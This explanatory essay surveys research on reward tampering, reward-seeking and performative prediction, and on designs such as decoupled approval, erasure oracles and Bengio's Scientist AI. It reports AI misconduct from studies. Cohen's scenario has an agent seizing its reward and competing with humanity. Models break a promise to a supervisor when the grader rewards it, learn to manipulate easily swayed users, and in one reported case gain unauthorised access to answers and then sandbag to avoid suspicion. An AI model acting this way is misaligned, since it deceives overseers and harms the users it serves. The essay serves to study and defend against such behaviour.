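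Cohen and colleagues' conclusion goes much further than a sheet of paper. The agent would then maximise the number its camera sees, for as long as possible. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from people, asteroids and other threats, so it would compete with humanity for energy and, if capable enough, win. Cohen lists the assumptions behind this in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview:

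- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It has no strong initial bias against the explanation based on the signal.
- The test is cheap.
- An agent with enough possible actions can probably gain lasting control of its reward, unless theory rules this out.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest if winning is possible.

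The argument does not apply to several kinds of agent. A chess program would probably violate the third assumption, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that describes the computer simulating the game. Short-sighted agents violate the fourth. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen suggests that shutting the agent in a sealed room with its operator could make the fifth false.

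A pessimistic agent avoids the second assumption. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent that gives each plan the lowest value it would have under any explanation the agent finds plausible. If one such explanation is that reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, tampering gets a low value, so the agent has no reason to try it. This protection depends on the agent still finding that explanation plausible.

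### Would it want the reward?

In the essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner objects that reward shapes an agent during training but need not become its goal. The podcast's hosts raised this objection with Cohen, using dog breeding as an analogy. If a breeder keeps whichever dogs perform a trick best, later generations will perform it too, though nobody gave them a treat to pursue.

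Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games and gets fifty tries at each. To do well, it must use the first few tries to learn what raises the score, and then do that. Cohen calls this deliberate optimisation of reward, whatever the agent's deeper motive.

The reply shows that some capable agents must treat a signal as evidence about their goal, but not that they would prefer the signal to what it indicates. A person can use the score to learn a game's rules without wanting to edit the memory cell that stores it. In Cohen's terms, such a player is strongly biased towards the explanation based on the game, and he says that "it believes reward comes from winning" and "it just wants to win" describe the same agent. Much of the dispute is therefore about the third assumption. Training without any tampering can't show whether that assumption holds,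 because an agent that wants the signal and one that wants to win would earn the same reward.

Designers could try to settle this by covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as false, but Cohen says the agent could then adopt the explanation "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the correction button". Each such exception makes the explanation more complicated, so enough of them might make the agent dismiss it, though he knows of no proof that they would.

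Cohen is also sceptical of Everitt and colleagues' remedies. He thinks a planning agent with a known reward function doesn't need to model that function as something it could change, so function tampering isn't a real problem for it. He does consider input tampering a real problem, but argues that the remedy of rewarding the agent's beliefs would require designers to write a perfect world model by hand. Everitt and colleagues think a learned model could be enough if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the true state. The agent's beliefs might then track diamonds or only images of diamonds, which is the same uncertainty as with the box and the camera.

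### Tampering without a causal model

Whichever side of this dispute is right, an agent can learn to tamper with its reward by trial and error, without foresight. It only has to stumble on an action that raises its reward, and training then makes that action more common. Everitt and colleagues cite experiments in which rats pressed a lever that stimulated their brains' pleasure centres and forgot to eat.

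In 2020, Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated world in which the agent's feedback passes through objects that it can disturb, to test for this. Uesato and colleagues proposed a remedy the same year, called decoupled approval. The agent draws two actions independently, carries out one of them, and asks for a rating of the other. Suppose an honest rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering makes every rating read 10. An ordinary learner compares 1 with 10 and learns to tamper. If the decoupled learner carries out each action half the time, the average ratings are

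work: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

tamper: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Working is still rated higher than tampering because the corruption raises both ratings equally. The action to be rated is drawn separately, which breaks its link with what the agent did, as in a randomised trial. The method would fail if tampering could raise only the ratings for tampering.

A planner, by contrast, can tamper the first time it has the chance, so its training record may contain no warning. To succeed, it must accurately predict how its action would change the reward process. A confounded model can make it overestimate or underestimate that effect. If engineers restart a scoring server only when they fix bugs that were lowering the agent's score, the logs will show higher scores after restarts. The agent may then restart the server to raise its score, even though the bug fixes caused the earlier increases. Poor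 causal knowledge therefore makes tampering less likely to succeed but doesn't reliably prevent attempts.

Learners can also settle on a shortcut that isn't in their interest. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), reinforcement learners with internal needs relieved those needs but ended their episodes without solving the task, although solving it was optimal in every setting the researchers checked. An incentive diagram would not predict this, because it shows which behavior would benefit a learner, which can differ from the behavior it learns.

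Language models can also learn to tamper directly through training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports tests in which models learned shortcuts, including manipulating an exposed score field. In some tests, the hidden shortcut became more common while performance on the normal measure held steady or improved. These results don't establish whether the models foresaw the effect or had only learned that the action led to reward.

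### Do current models pursue reward?

Much of the recent evidence concerns reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. It differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A game-playing boat that circles for points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A model that decides against rigging a software test because its grader, the process that scores its outputs, would detect it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

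Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the causal effect of a model's beliefs about its grader on what it does. Their measure compares two copies of a model, trained on documents that swap what the grader and the other authority want:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

This is an intervention on beliefs. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be simpler, but models may disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives these rates of broken promises for two versions of o3 from a training run without safety training:

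| Version | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke promises 87% of the time, close to its rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. But the belief that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the model from breaking promises. This suggests that whether a model behaves honestly in tests can depend on what it thinks the tests reward.

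The measure also gave the expected result for a model that Redwood Research had separately trained to hack rewards. That model's average gap on a coding-style preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned to hack rewards less strongly.

The growth during training may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the effect in the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The o3 results also varied between tests. Siding with a grader is also different from tampering with it, since the models in the promise test were choosing whom to please, not changing how the grader worked.

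Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. According to a toy model in *Physics of RL*, variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure for reward-seeking. If a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to earn reward, but it has only 10 if the attempts are spread over 1,000 environments. The habit of working out what the grader checks and doing that can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare.

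If this holds for real models, it complicates the earlier advice to vary the training data. Moving the coin helped the CoinRun agent because the reward depended on reaching the coin, not the wall. Adding environments doesn't separate the grader from the designers' intentions in the same way, because the grader determines the reward in every environment.

Some models have done more than try to please a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was predicting how its output would affect its overseers. If an agent only tried to find out how it would be scored, it would be harder to tell what it would do next, because knowing how a score works helps with doing the task well, gaming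 the score and tampering with it.

Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to test for planned tampering. In an isolated environment, researchers would give two copies of a model a scoring system unlike any in their training. One copy would believe that a file it can edit determines its score. The other would believe that a separate computer recalculates the score and ignores the file. If both copies edited the file equally often, the likely cause would be habit or curiosity. If only the copy that expected editing to raise its score did so, it would be tampering because it foresaw the effect on its reward.

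## What happens when a system's predictions change what it predicts?

If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may read the forecast, withdraw their money and bring the bank down. A prediction is performative if publishing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory of such predictions for machine learning. In one of its examples, a lender judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a driver brakes after a collision warning.

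A forecaster can raise its score without any reward tampering, by making the world easier to forecast.

Publishing a forecast q is an action, so the relevant probability of an outcome y is P(y | do(q)). Perdomo and colleagues likewise treat the data that follow from using a model as the result of a do-intervention on the model's parameters. Past records can mislead about the effects of acting on a forecast. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthmatic patients. Their risk was lower because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that treated them less aggressively because of the forecast would make it false.

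### Two bank runs

Suppose the chance of a run on a bank depends on the published forecast q:

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Suppose that publishing a forecast q makes the probability of the event 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 20% then leads to a 26% chance, and a forecast of 90% to an 82% chance. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after publication, which here requires q = 0.1 + 0.8q. The only solution is q = 0.5.

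Repeated retraining approaches this solution. If a model starts by predicting a 20% chance of a run, runs happen 26% of the time, so retraining moves its prediction to 26%, then to 30.8%. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes in the model have small enough effects on the data. They call the resulting model performatively stable, meaning that no other model would do better on the data this one produces.

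However, the self-consistent forecast need not have the best score. The average squared error of a forecast is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q²

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only correct forecast scores worst because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example, in which methods for finding stable predictions converge to the largest possible error.

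Suppose a different bank has a 5% chance of a run if the forecast is below 50%, and a 95% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are both self-consistent, and both have an average squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Scoring forecasts on accuracy therefore does not favor the one that saves the bank. An audit would not reveal the difference either, since about 95% of the banks given a 95% forecast would suffer runs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape the data while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

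### Knowing about an influence and exploiting it

A forecaster can relate to its own influence in three ways, illustrated here with the first bank:

- It can forecast its influence correctly. Asked what would happen if the newspaper printed 20%, it answers 26%.
- It can be blind to its influence. If it learned from years when nobody published forecasts and runs happened 30% of the time, it prints 30%, and the chance becomes 34%.
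- Its training can lead it to exploit its influence. If training selects for low squared error after publication, it prints 0% or 100%.

A forecaster that can predict how its forecasts affect the outcome could use that ability to find the self-consistent forecast of 50% instead of exploiting its influence. A forecaster can also exploit its influence without being able to predict it. If developers ran a thousand forecasters and kept the ones with the best scores, a program that always printed 0% would be kept, even though it makes no predictions about its readers.

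Krueger and colleagues tested this second possibility. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Their simplest learner has no inputs, only two adjustable numbers, and predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so it is meant to predict 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one quantity, the other stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and, if the other quantity has a variance of 1, removes 1 from it at the next step.

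Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, because it adjusts each prediction using only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often came to predict more than 0.5, even though accuracy was measured as before and a learner with only two numbers can't foresee anything.

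In another test, an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward but lowers the next one by 1, so an agent trained only on current reward should defect. A simple learner did, but agents often cooperated when population-based training was used. Even without population-based training, Q-learning agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

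Confounding explains the Q-learning result. The agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while most of its defections follow defection and earn −1/2. The previous move influences both the current move and the reward, which can hide the benefit of defecting. So an agent can learn to act as if it cared about its future because it misjudges the effect of its current action.

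Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers built the users' responses into the simulation, so the results show that a training method can amplify such changes but don't measure how large the changes are in real services.

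As a remedy, they rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that when a learner changed one copy, another learner got the benefit. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news service.

### Language models trained on people's reactions

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and a rating is an effect of the answer on its reader. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training selects for outputs that steer people instead of just informing them.

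In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Models trained on the users' feedback learned to manipulate the users who were easy to sway, even when only 2% were, and behaved normally with the rest. Averaging the models' behavior over all users could easily hide the manipulation.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI reduces people's prosocial intentions and promotes dependence. The study is evidence that sycophantic answers affect people, but it doesn't establish whether training selected the answers for those effects.

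### Scoring answers that nobody reads

One remedy is to score a forecast only when it can't have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions:

- The oracle gives an answer o about some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
- With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer.
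- Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The best answer is then E(F | erasure), the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. If erasures are random, this is also the interventional forecast. Everitt and colleagues represent the design as a causal diagram with two copies of the world. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other one.

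The drawback is that people read forecasts about a world in which they didn't read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the oracle learns to answer 6, and the profit is then

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

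The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero in erasures but not when people read its answers.

This drawback is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them. In that paper's version of the oracle, answers are erased only in the imagined world it plans with, so people read every real answer.

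The original design also limits which questions people can ask. An oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment will work only if someone also tests the treatment during erasures. If users respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict what happens after they read the second oracle's answer. The automatic scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate.

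### Scoring forecasts that people do read

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the best score from reporting the probabilities they believe. This guarantee normally assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of the assumption to John McCarthy in 1956.

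*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without the assumption, every strictly proper rule has cases where the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild conditions, this is almost always the case. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is less extreme than squared error but has the same fault. For the first bank, a forecast of about 4% or 96% gets the highest logarithmic score and makes the true chance about 13% or 87%.

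If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence on them has a known limit, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a self-consistent one as they like. But the rule must penalize a given mistake exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee such closeness.

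Even the special rules favour some self-consistent forecasts over others. In a bank-run example from the same paper, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, and the rule will favour either the lowest or the highest. Designers could make it favour the lowest, but they would need to know beforehand which outcome they wanted. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes simple rules that discourage manipulation in a model that also includes audits.

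Another approach changes how training uses the score. Each training step treats the outcome's probability as fixed and improves only the forecast, so it never rewards the forecast for moving the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can lead to self-consistent forecasts. If there are several, the one the model reaches depends on where training starts. For the second bank, a model that starts at 30% moves to 5%, and one that starts at 60% moves to 95%. The model may therefore settle on the forecast that causes a bank run, even though nothing in training selects for a run.

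### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues go further and separate the forecaster from whatever decides what to publish. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own outputs, but training never selects it for those effects.

Its training data separate claims from facts. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim someone made, with its source and date. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company's statement that its product is safe is recorded as something the company said, and whether the product is safe is a separate question.

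The design must then keep the predictor from learning only what people say. Whenever a record contains a claim, a helper network called the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations, and the predictor assigns that explanation a probability. One fact can explain many records, such as measurements and statements by unrelated people, so Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than a separate account of each statement would. They assume this rather than prove it, and they want it tested.

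The predictor must also treat its published forecasts as interventions. When it learns that the system published q, it may update its beliefs about the future but not about the past. This rule would also prevent self-delusion.

Consequence-invariance is the requirement that training never favours a predictor because of what its outputs cause. Training uses a fixed dataset, and its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from that dataset and the system's initial assumptions. Developers may not reward a predictor for its effects, or choose between saved versions by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be. This would rule out the kind of selection that caused problems in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Later results may go into a new dataset for another training run, but only as ordinary records.

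The formal definition uses shuffles of possible futures. A permitted shuffle σ leaves the past and all initial probabilities unchanged. If J(Q) is the training loss of predictor Q, and σQ is the same predictor with the futures relabelled, then

J(Q) = J(σQ)

Each training update must also treat Q and σQ alike. If two futures are equally likely beforehand and training favours a predictor for bringing about one of them, swapping the futures' labels would change the loss, which violates this requirement.

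For example, suppose a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast sets the odds of each move within certain limits. A predictor that satisfies the same symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. But it could steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's language can express.

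### Choosing what to publish

Ordinary software around the predictor, called the scaffold, deals with self-fulfilling forecasts. It looks for a forecast that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where x is the context of the question. For the second bank, it finds 5% and 95%, and it must choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which is less likely to cause harm.

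A guardrail, which also uses the predictor, withholds any forecast that would make the log-odds of harm too much higher than if the system published nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% if the system publishes nothing, and the guardrail allows the log-odds to rise by at most 1. It would withhold a forecast of 95%, which would raise the log-odds by 5.1, but allow one of 5%, which would lower them by 0.7. At the first bank, the only self-consistent forecast is 50%, and the guardrail would withhold it because publishing it raises the log-odds by 2.2.

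Some questions have no self-consistent answer. If a forecast below 50% made a run 95% likely and any other forecast made it 5% likely, no forecast would match the probability it produced. The scaffold could publish the forecast with the smallest error, but that would be about 50% and wrong by about 45 percentage points. It would be more informative to tell readers how likely a run would be after each possible forecast.

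### What Bengio and colleagues have and have not shown

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some specified harm too far even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which takes 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made each necessary error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

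Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one mistaken belief about mental health could affect every conversation. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the theorem follows by simple algebra once C is limited, so the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. They can't calculate either directly, and they haven't established that R is small for any specific danger.

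They also present no trained predictor and no finished method for separating claims from facts. Their accuracy results apply in the limit of enough data and computation. The safety argument doesn't cover misuse, honest errors from missing data, agents built around the predictor, or several predictors interacting.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues argue that a forecaster trained for accuracy doesn't benefit from making the world more predictable, because training compares its predictions with a fixed dataset, and changing the world can't improve its score. This argument works within a single training run. Across many runs, though, a company may keep the design that sells best or pleases users most, which would select designs for their effects on the world even if every run used a fixed dataset.

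Another objection is that choosing between self-consistent forecasts is a form of steering by the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but argue that an explicit rule can be inspected, unlike a preference hidden in a network's weights. An auditor could easily check the rule for the two bank forecasts, but this would be much harder if the system were choosing among thousands of possible reports, each with different effects on its readers.

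Critics may also doubt that a system that only predicts can compete with agents that run experiments and use tools. The reply is that the scaffold can search, run code and propose actions while the predictor estimates the risks. But if developers then trained the predictor on the results of those actions, consequence-invariance would no longer hold.

Finally, a network might contain knowledge that its stated probabilities don't reflect. The Explainer is meant to expose the reasons behind a forecast, and training penalises inconsistent reasons. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, because the network could still contain knowledge that its explanations leave out. They argue that a hidden goal would have to cause many coordinated errors to do serious harm, so this reply again depends on predictors that make such errors being rare.
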